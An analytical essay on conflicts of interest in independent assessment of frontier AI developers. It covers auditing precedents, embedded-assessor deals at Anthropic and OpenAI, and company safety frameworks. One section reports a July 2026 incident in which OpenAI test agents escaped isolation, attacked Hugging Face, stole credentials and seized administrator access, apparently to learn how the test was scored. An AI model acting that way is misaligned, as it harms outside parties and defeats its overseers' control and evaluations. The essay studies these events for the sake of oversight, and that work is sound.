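Letting a company choose its assessor can bias the result even if every assessor is honest. The outsider in the earlier example was equally likely to report 12% or 0.75% for the 3% model. Suppose the developer can hire several such assessors, whose errors are independent, and keep unwelcome reports private. Its chance of getting at least one figure below its 1% limit is 50% with one assessor, 88% with three, and 97% with five.

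Having a regulator assign auditors removes this opportunity, and it has the best evidence of any remedy here because it was part of the Gujarat package. The main objection is that the regulator has to know which auditors are competent. A random draw works for sampling wastewater, which any certified auditor can do, but it could do harm if it sent software security specialists to judge whether a model helps people make biological weapons. A regulator can also be too friendly to the industry, as FAA managers were when they overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor.

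Current American proposals mostly let AI developers choose their own auditors. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire government-licensed organizations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut has enacted a pilot that lets the state approve up to five such organizations. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* criticizes these plans because developers would typically select and pay the organizations that certify them. Gujarat's old audit system had the same structure. The state certified auditors and could revoke a certificate for false reporting, but plants shopped among the auditors.

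A commentary in Fortune (2026) defends the FRONTIER Act by pointing out that public companies don't decide whether their own accounts deserve a clean audit. They do, however, choose and pay the firm that decides. Licensing can exclude incompetent assessors and still leave the others just as eager to please their clients.

Under pooled funding, companies would no longer pay their assessors directly. At present Anthropic pays one outside assessor, Accenture, while METR relies largely on donations. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that developers put about 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. They estimate that a top company would contribute $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large American companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose the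 assessors and pay them.

The pool in Gujarat is some evidence for this idea, but plants did not contribute to it and could not withdraw. A voluntary AI fund would depend on the developers whose influence it was meant to limit, and a developer that disliked its assessments could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie also want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to help start the fund. A legal duty to pay would make the fund safer, as would a rule that contributors have no say in who assesses them.

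### Rotation and bans on other business

Rotation replaces the auditor after a fixed term. An auditor who must leave has less future income from the client to protect, and the next one can question past decisions without admitting a mistake. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, American law has required an audit's lead partner to rotate every five years, but the accounting firm can stay. Moore and colleagues want the whole firm to rotate, and they would also prevent the client from firing it before the term ends.

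Studies disagree on whether mandatory rotation improves audits. Gujarat's experience is a reason to doubt that it does. False reports were common there even though the old rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who has to leave one client must find another, and leniency may help. Rotation therefore seems to need some limit on the company's choice of its next auditor.

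The usual objection to rotation is that a new auditor takes time to learn the business. Moore and colleagues reply that a cozy relationship between auditor and client is at least as dangerous as unfamiliarity. The objection is stronger for frontier AI, where few organizations have the necessary skills and an assessor may need months to understand a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive.

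Another remedy is to ban auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. Moore and colleagues cite an estimate that, by 1999, such services brought the major accounting firms 66% of their revenue and 70% of their profits. An auditor who upset a client could therefore lose much more than the audit fee. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned many of these services, but it left out tax advice and allowed exemptions.

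Some studies found that large consulting fees biased auditors, while others found no such effect. Supporters of combining the roles say that a consultant who knows the business does a better audit. Enron's chairman made this case to the SEC, calling Andersen's dual role "valuable to the investing public" in a letter that Andersen's lead auditor at Enron had written for him.

The accounting scholar Mark Nelson responded to this mixed evidence by calling for more research before reform. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated* (2006), Bazerman, Moore and colleagues replied that doing nothing was riskier than reform. The case for banning AI assessors from selling other services to developers is fairly strong, because the market is young and few assessors depend on such sales yet. But a ban would weaken testing if the only people able to test a model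 well were also the ones helping the developer build its safeguards.

### Checking the checkers

Repeat checks make false reporting risky even when auditors know that nobody will review most of their work. If a checker repeats a random 20% of readings, an auditor who falsifies ten has about an 11% chance that none of the ten will be repeated. The evidence from Gujarat is promising, but the checks there were introduced alongside other reforms. Duflo and colleagues also warn that checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

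In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created a public board to inspect accounting firms and punish those that break its auditing standards. Inspectors can tell from an auditor's files that she skipped a required step, but they are less likely to detect bias if she completed every step and interpreted the evidence in the client's favor, because her files will contain sensible reasons for her conclusion.

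A regulator could ask a second team to rerun a random sample of an AI assessor's tests on the same version of the model. This would catch invented or careless results. To catch bias as well, the second team could interpret the raw results before reading the first team's report. The main objection is that repeating a test does not show whether it was the right test. Two AI assessors could get identical scores on a test that misses the danger, whereas in Gujarat everyone agreed on what to measure and on the legal limit.

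### Insurers with money at stake

Moore and colleagues describe a 2002 proposal by Ronen to drop the legal requirement for public companies to have their accounts audited. Companies would instead have to buy insurance against lawsuits over inaccurate accounts, and the insurer would hire the auditor. The auditor would then answer to someone who loses money if the report is too favorable, and investors could read a high premium as a sign that the insurer doubted the accounts. AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance for AI developers for similar reasons.

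An insurer may also have more reason to prevent harm than any one of its customers does. LawAI, a legal research group, gives the example of fire insurance. Making one house fire-resistant also protects the neighbors, but the owner ignores that benefit when deciding what to spend. A company that insures most of the street saves money on every house that doesn't burn. If one insurer covered several AI developers, it could similarly gain by spreading a safety method from one to the others.

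This only works if the insurer can pay the claim. Suppose a policy covers $10 billion of damage from the catastrophe in the earlier example. The developer's 0.6% estimate would justify a yearly premium of about $60 million, before the insurer's costs and profit. At the true risk of 3%, claims would average $300 million a year. An insurer with $10 billion of its own money would lose an average of $240 million a year by trusting the developer's estimate, so it has a strong reason to make its own.

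An insurer with only $1 billion would go bankrupt if the catastrophe happened, and others would bear the rest of the damage. At a $60 million premium, it would make an average profit of about $28 million a year even if it knew the true risk was 3%. A law that required insurance without requiring enough capital could reward the least careful insurer.

Competition creates another problem because the lowest quote tends to come from whichever insurer most underestimates the risk. A developer shopping for a cheap policy will therefore often end up with an insurer that is too optimistic. Insurers in established markets learn from frequent claims, but an insurer that underpriced the 3% catastrophe would still have a 97% chance of a profitable year.

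Experience with related risks is not encouraging. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers often can't see which AI models their customers use or whether those customers have the controls they claim. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. These customers are mostly businesses that use AI, whereas frontier developers are few, and a law could force them to open their records to an insurer. But some insurers want less exposure to AI. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots.

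The most serious objection is that some AI catastrophes would cost more than any insurer could pay. Once an insurer is bankrupt, further damage costs it nothing, so it has no financial reason to treat a disaster that kills millions as worse than one that only bankrupts it. Insurance is better suited to harms such as a large cyberattack, which could cost billions of dollars but leave the insurer solvent and the courts functioning.

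## Outside assessors at frontier AI developers

In the Gujarat experiment, someone other than the factory chose and paid the auditor. Frontier AI developers mostly choose their own outside assessors, decide what the assessors may see, and can remove material from what the assessors publish. But assessors saw much more in late 2026 than a year before, because Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let some of them work inside the companies.

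### From testing a model to working inside the company

Outside assessors mostly used to test models shortly before release. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI reported that the outside testers of its o3 model were the American and British government AI institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. They received early versions of o3 as well as the one OpenAI planned to launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) said such testing was meant to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards.

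A tester in this position learns how the model responds to an outsider's instructions, but not which tests the company dropped, how its staff explained away a bad result, or how the model behaves when the company's own engineers use it. In the release decision described at the start, she cannot see most of the points where a stake in the outcome can distort judgment.

Pre-release tests have improved by keeping some questions secret from developers, who could otherwise train a model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes new confidential benchmarks, including one for biosecurity, and quotes three Google DeepMind researchers who wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". However, this secrecy doesn't give testers any more information about the developer.

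An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with some of the access its staff have. Charnock, Williams, Kara and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that much of the risk depends on how a developer uses and controls its models internally, which nobody can examine from outside. They add that having assessors work on site lets a company share secrets more securely than if it sent them elsewhere. They want assessors to have the same access as employees who do similar work, under terms agreed in advance, and to publish detailed reports at least every three months.

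They also want the assessments to run continuously. Suppose a company averages three serious near misses a year, at random times. The chance that none occurs during an assessor's stay is about 71% for six weeks, 37% for four months and 5% for a full year. Assessors can read the records of earlier incidents, but only if somebody noticed and recorded them and the company grants access.

### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

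The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave outsiders their first close look at a serious failure inside a frontier developer. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. According to a summary by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing its internal credentials and copying private code. Agents also gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

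OpenAI invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to investigate the attack. They spent two days on site and returned twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones (2026). METR's August report concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. A company embarrassed by the attack would have struggled to make that claim credibly on its own.

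The investigators could not read all 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading for six eight-hour days would have had about seven seconds for each item. The investigators therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which their report described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterward that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. He also said the field lacked good ways to understand what a group of AI agents is doing and aiming at.

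The count of messages is therefore more reliable than the explanation of the attack, since a simple program can count messages but explaining the attack requires someone to interpret them. More days would have helped with reading the messages but would not have supplied the missing methods, and an embedded evaluator with a year's access would face the same difficulty.

### METR and Accenture at Anthropic

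In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in an essay that developers bring outside evaluators into their offices, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match this and spoke of "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on October 15. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR could publish without prior approval, though Anthropic could make limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. METR could also tell the public what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether METR thought the removal was justified.

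UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report, says METR's access was the highest of three tiers. Assessors in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Assessors in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR was the only assessor in the highest tier at the time.

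Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners permanently in the largest banks. METR has similar access but less power. Bank examiners can demand documents by law and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR needs Anthropic's permission to be there. METR can publish, however, while the public rarely sees what bank examiners find.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first major report under close access, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR said it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

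Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment. The categories it had announced three weeks earlier, in October, were much narrower. The assessment may have run under separate terms, but a reader who knew only the October announcement would have expected to see more.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up other developers. This concern is reasonable, because the best evidence of how a company accelerates its research is also what a rival would most like to copy. But readers cannot check whether the redacted evidence supports the report's conclusions. METR said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to put it together. Motivated reasoning most easily biases judgments about ambiguous evidence like this, so the report's value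 depends heavily on whether METR has a stake in the answer.

Anthropic has also named a commercial assessor, the consulting firm Accenture, which it pays. In December 2025 the two companies also announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on Anthropic's Claude models and help large companies adopt them. This partnership raises the same concern as the consulting work that accounting firms sold to the companies they audited. Accenture does not depend on one assessment fee, since it has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year from thousands of clients. But its managers who sell Claude projects may depend heavily on good relations with Anthropic, which a harsh report could damage.

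### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It had signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, research organizations that study how AI models behave or work internally. The table draws on their announcements and OpenAI's. Alignment here means whether a model does what its developers intend. Reinforcement learning is training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

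| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone could tell | Misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings, to find and fix faults during training |
| Duration | Four months, with a team of six | A first phase limited to that one run | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more weeks planned in early 2027 | Continuing collaboration |
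| Access to staff | Employees whom OpenAI has approved, and others on request | The announced access consists of model versions and records | Researchers who can provide context | Works with OpenAI's researchers, the main audience for its findings |
| What OpenAI can redact | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavorable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
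| Publication | Two reports | Findings, after redaction | A report on released models only | Lessons and findings as the work proceeds |

The four do different jobs. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out claims that could turn out to be false: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' control, that tests could not provoke such subversion, that it had not happened during internal use, and that the relevant reasoning would be detectable. Goodfire's researchers will mainly help OpenAI's engineers improve models. That may improve safety more than a critical report would, but it makes Goodfire more like a contractor than an auditor. Some of the outside work in the wider program also tests the systems developers use to monitor their own agents.

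Transluce published its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026). Its staff can examine a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. They can also see selected tests, many transcripts, and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Transluce can ask for more during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

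Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Of the five parts of independence, the arrangement is strong on pay, weak on appointment and tenure, and mixed on access and publication.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release, will receive Transluce's findings without redactions. This may be the arrangement's most useful feature, because it gives the committee an account of OpenAI's safety tests that management did not write. Transluce can also take disputes about access directly to the committee.

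The public will learn less than the committee because Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The committee could therefore learn of a serious fault in one of these models without the public finding out. This is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any question of a public release arose.

An unusual rule bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from having rumors published as findings. It also lets OpenAI decline to confirm an awkward fact, though Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined and explain what its report omits as a result.

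### Whether the terms meet the pledge

Critics compare the program with Altman's promise in September. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story from Boise State Public Radio, reports objections from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She says that the assessors' access is very narrow and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. None of the assessors can read Slack, where staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

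That last restriction would probably have mattered at Boeing. The delegated employees who knew about the ten-second simulator test did not report it to the FAA, although nothing forbade them to. If an OpenAI engineer wanted to raise a similar doubt, the company would know about the conversation before it had really begun.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes a footnote in which OpenAI says METR's scope is "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had wanted a broad survey of misalignment and asked to analyze internal incidents.

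OpenAI replies that the access is deep in the areas that matter. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors would see some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they are the most important for testing key safety claims. The company told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. It also has a security argument for restricting access. An outsider who can read every internal message could leak secrets about products, customers or methods of attack, and a company that has just lost control of its own agents has good reason to limit who can access its systems.

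The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. Transluce says in its announcement that its access is "not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. In ordinary usage, a person who may speak only to approved colleagues, for six weeks, does not have an employee's access. Anthropic, a direct competitor, also considered something much closer to the promise workable, as its terms for METR show.

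It is less clear whether OpenAI is retreating from the pledge or working up to it. Mowshowitz thinks the terms fall well short, but he welcomes them because he considers the assessors credible and the investigations worthwhile. The follow-up with Transluce should help settle the matter. OpenAI has said that it intends to include information on how test results inform release decisions, which pre-release testers never saw. If the final agreement omits or cuts back that information, the critics' reading will look much stronger.

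### Three dismissals in October

The dispute is sharper because OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers in October. All three had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and one, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators.

According to Mowshowitz, the dismissals were for inappropriately sharing information during a safety collaboration with outsiders. A company could reasonably dismiss someone for that. Embedded evaluation requires a developer to show outsiders things it has never shown anyone else, and it will not keep doing so for long if employees decide for themselves what to share. On this view, enforcing the rules makes deeper access possible.

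The researchers think OpenAI is going back on its word. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that in the week he left, he watched outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. He said he asked colleagues why they were negotiating when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

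These accounts do not directly contradict each other, since the researchers may have broken a rule and OpenAI may also have become less willing to share. All three had worked with the investigators, which would be expected if OpenAI was punishing cooperation. It would also be expected if the rule concerned sharing information with outsiders, since only people in contact with outsiders could break it. The timing does not establish OpenAI's motive. To judge that, someone independent would need to see what the three shared, what the rules said, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches elsewhere in the company.

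Employees who have seen three colleagues lose their jobs over a safety collaboration will probably say less to the next assessor, whether or not the dismissals were fair. OpenAI could reduce this reticence by stating in writing, before an assessment begins, what staff may tell the assessors without asking permission. UA.News reports that Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment.

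The whistleblower rules in California and Illinois protect employees who report to the authorities or to certain colleagues. An employee who confides in an embedded evaluator may have no protection, because the evaluator is neither.

### Ties between assessors and developers

Few people can assess a frontier model, and most of those who can have worked for or with the companies that build such models. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI. Miles Brundage, who runs the auditing research group AVERI, led OpenAI's policy research. Apollo Research lists several earlier joint projects with OpenAI. Mowshowitz notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

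METR responds to concerns about its ties to developers mainly by pointing to its funding. It relies on donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its assessments, although it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. This removes the incentive that distorted audits in Gujarat. But METR still needs access from developers to have much to report, and a developer that disliked one report could refuse access for the next. Its staff also move in the same professional circles as the people they assess and may share their hopes for the technology.

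However, METR's conduct is some evidence of its independence. It published detailed criticism of the staff survey that Anthropic used to clear Claude Opus 4.6, and it told readers that the most informative evidence was missing from its November report. An assessor anxious to please its host would have been tempted to leave out both. These examples don't show that METR's risk estimates are unbiased, since a person can be candid about procedures and still unknowingly favor a conclusion. A second team with different ties could test for such bias by independently reading the same raw evidence.

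### Four levels of assurance

The term "independent assessment" can cover anything from an afternoon's work to a year's. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 as AVERI's founding framework, defines four AI Assurance Levels to make such differences visible. The lowest level covers audits of particular systems over a limited time. The highest involves continuous verification, with methods meant to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor.

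The levels describe how confident a reader can be in an audit's conclusions, not how safe the company is. A thorough audit can find that a company is doing badly. To see how an audit's depth affects confidence in a clean report, suppose that one developer in five has a serious undisclosed safety problem. Suppose also that a light audit would detect such a problem 30% of the time and a deep one 90% of the time, and that neither raises false alarms. The table gives the chance that a developer with a clean report has a problem anyway.

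| | Chance of a hidden problem |
|---|---|
| Before any audit | 20% |
| After a clean light audit | 15% |
| After a clean deep audit | 2% |

The light audit hardly changes the picture, but the company can advertise both as a clean report from an independent assessor.

On a rough reading, Transluce's six-week engagement with selected models and tests ranks near the bottom of the scale. METR's work at Anthropic ranks higher because METR has broader access. Neither is close to the top, because an assessor who sees only what a company's own systems record would struggle to detect altered records. That may be acceptable for now, since motivated reasoning can occur without anyone falsifying a log, and an assessor with honest records and time to read them could correct much of it.

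The levels could also mislead boards and regulators, who may treat a high level as a guarantee even if the auditor examined the wrong thing in great depth. Methods for the highest level are still immature, so a law that required it soon would probably lead to audits that claimed that level without meeting its standard.

### What the law requires

Most of these arrangements are voluntary. OpenAI says its program supports the commitments it made in the White House Accord, which has no legal force.

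California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law does not require developers to hire an outside assessor, and a developer that used none could comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

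New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and largely follows California's approach. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's 15 days, and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. An office with its own staff could eventually ask a developer questions about an assessment that the developer would prefer not to answer, which would not be possible under a disclosure rule alone.

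The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on testing. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They are excused if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and could not find anyone suitable. The second exception is understandable while so few people can do the work, but it gives developers little reason to help the field grow. The code is a voluntary way of complying with the EU's AI Act. The Act itself provides a stronger check, because it lets the European Commission evaluate a model and appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Those experts would answer to the regulator, as the auditors in Gujarat did under the new system.

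The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require audits of the largest developers but still let those developers choose and pay the auditors. It would help most if it also settled the matters that OpenAI's assessors had to negotiate one at a time, such as which staff they can talk to and who decides on redactions.

A lawsuit may reveal more information than any of these rules. California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". These are allegations that OpenAI will have the chance to answer. But in a civil case the state can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, whether or not the company has put them on an approved list. Although a court sees the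 evidence only after the harm and decides liability rather than trying to estimate risk accurately, it does not need the company's invitation.

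## AI developers' internal safeguards compared with standards in other industries

Embedded evaluators check judgments that a developer's own staff have usually already made. Which staff make them, and who can overrule them, depends on the company's safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

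### Who assesses, who decides and who can overrule

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's safeguards and makes a recommendation, but company leaders make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for when safeguards are required. A model reaches the High threshold if it could make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it could open up new routes to severe harm, and it then needs safeguards during development too.

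Those leaders can also decide without the group's participation, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. OpenAI's board can reverse the leaders' decisions.

Anthropic's chief executive makes decisions together with a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves training and deployment and also oversees whether the company follows its framework and puts enough resources into it. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether this officer belongs to the first or second line of defence. A bank's risk officer would be in a similar position if they approved trades and then checked whether the bank had kept to its limits.

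The other three companies disclose less.

| | Who reviews the risk | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leaders | The board, which has a safety committee |
| Anthropic | Internal teams, which report to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the officer | The board and the trust receive the reports, but the framework does not create a board risk committee |
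| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", which it does not name | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Internal teams, with outside experts "where relevant" | A leadership team | Nobody specified; the framework gives the board no power over deployment |
| xAI | No advisory body specified | Nobody specified | Nobody specified |

Of the five developers, only Anthropic has a dedicated executive whose role resembles a chief risk officer's. OpenAI's advisory group has no veto, so its influence depends on whether executives usually follow its advice. The Future of Life Institute recommends that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the group and that Google DeepMind clarify which body, if any, can stop a deployment over its executives' objections.

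### Pledges to pause

In METR's comparison, nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment and eight had conditions for halting development. Anthropic's conditions were among the firmest. The company had pledged not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until its safeguards had reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

When Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, it dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors don't. It no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over them. Anthropic published its reasons at length, which Stelling and colleagues contrast with other companies' unexplained changes. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

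Other developers had already made similar changes. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's April 2025 policy revision could allow it to release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Its previous policy had ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk". The Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier pause commitments and that Meta had weakened its own.

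A serious argument for making a pause conditional is that if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the world may get the dangerous model anyway, with worse safeguards. But a conditional pledge also requires the company to judge how close its rivals are, and motivated reasoning can bias that judgment too, since the company knows much less about their models than about its own.

Waiving a risk limit when a rival is about to release something similar can also make accurate risk assessment irrelevant. Suppose the assessor in the earlier example correctly reports a 3% risk, and the company's limit is 1%. Executives who believe that a rival is close can accept her estimate and still release the model. If two companies both have this rule and each expects the other to continue, neither will pause, even if both would prefer to.

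The wording of a framework's thresholds can make it depend on competitors in ways that are easy to miss. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, so the baseline does not rise as AI improves. Meta's critical threshold depends on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a dangerous model might not meet it if a rival's model could already do the same thing.

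It is also unclear which promises a government could enforce. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that the law does not make clear what counts as a violation. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said its Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. If regulators enforce only the compliance documents, companies may find it easier to break their more ambitious promises than their other ones.

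### Two attempts to score the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework scored 0% on any criterion it did not mention and 100% if it met the highest possible standard. One researcher scored the first three groups, another scored governance, and two more then checked every score for consistency.

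The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* grades AI companies on more than their safety frameworks. For the Summer 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, using public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in six areas, each grading the areas they knew. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

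| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SaferAI scores** | | | | | |
| Executive risk officer | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Advisory committee | 10% | 90% | Not given | 25% | Not given |
| Internal audit | 25% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| External audit | 75% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Board risk committee | 25% | 90% | 10% or less | 10% or less | 10% or less |
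| Oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Governance overall | 49% | 35% | 12% | 15% | 16% |
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% | 16% |
| **AI Safety Index grades** | | | | | |
| Safety framework | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| All six areas | C+ | C | C | D+ | F |

Across all twelve companies, the median framework scored 18%. A company that copied the best provision anyone had adopted on each criterion would score 54%. The gap was widest in governance, where the median was 20% and copying the best provisions would raise the score to 75%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the main problem in governance is adoption, because banks and nuclear operators worked out long ago how to set up risk committees and internal audit. Methods for analyzing catastrophic AI risk are harder to borrow from other industries,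 and even the best provisions in that area would score only 39%.

Two of the lowest results directly concern biased judgment. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, so the 1% limit in the earlier example is more precise than most real limits. All twelve companies also scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

These scores measure what companies wrote down. xAI received 75% for committing to disclose risks publicly, but released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results its framework had promised. A company could also do more than it publishes, and a framework can describe a process that works badly. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company, which came third overall. Stelling and colleagues would want an auditor to avoid this kind of tie, though it does not prove that the score is wrong.

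The Index covers conduct as well as written policy, which helps explain why xAI scores so much worse there. However, its grades depend more on the panel. The institute chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, but one of them founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Strong prior views would count as an intellectual conflict under the FDA's guidance on trial committees. The panel also used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence to grade the frameworks, so the agreement between the two scorecards is weaker confirmation than it appears.

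The attack on Hugging Face was an early test of the institute's grades, and in this case the reviewers' written comments were more useful than the grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, about five weeks before the attack, and ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. But its reviewers identified as a gap OpenAI's statement that outside testing was finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the attack came from agents that OpenAI was testing internally.

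### What internal audit would add

Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%. Internal auditors have more access than most outsiders, so they could trace a risk estimate from the choice of tests to the release decision without relying on the summary that executives receive.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, divide the possible work into three levels.

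| Level | What the auditor checks | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost and disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Whether tests reveal what the model can do and whether safeguards block harmful requests | Quickly, as new ways of attacking models appear | High |
| System | Whether access controls, logs, monitoring and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether committees, release rules, warnings to superiors and overrides work as intended | Slowest | Low |

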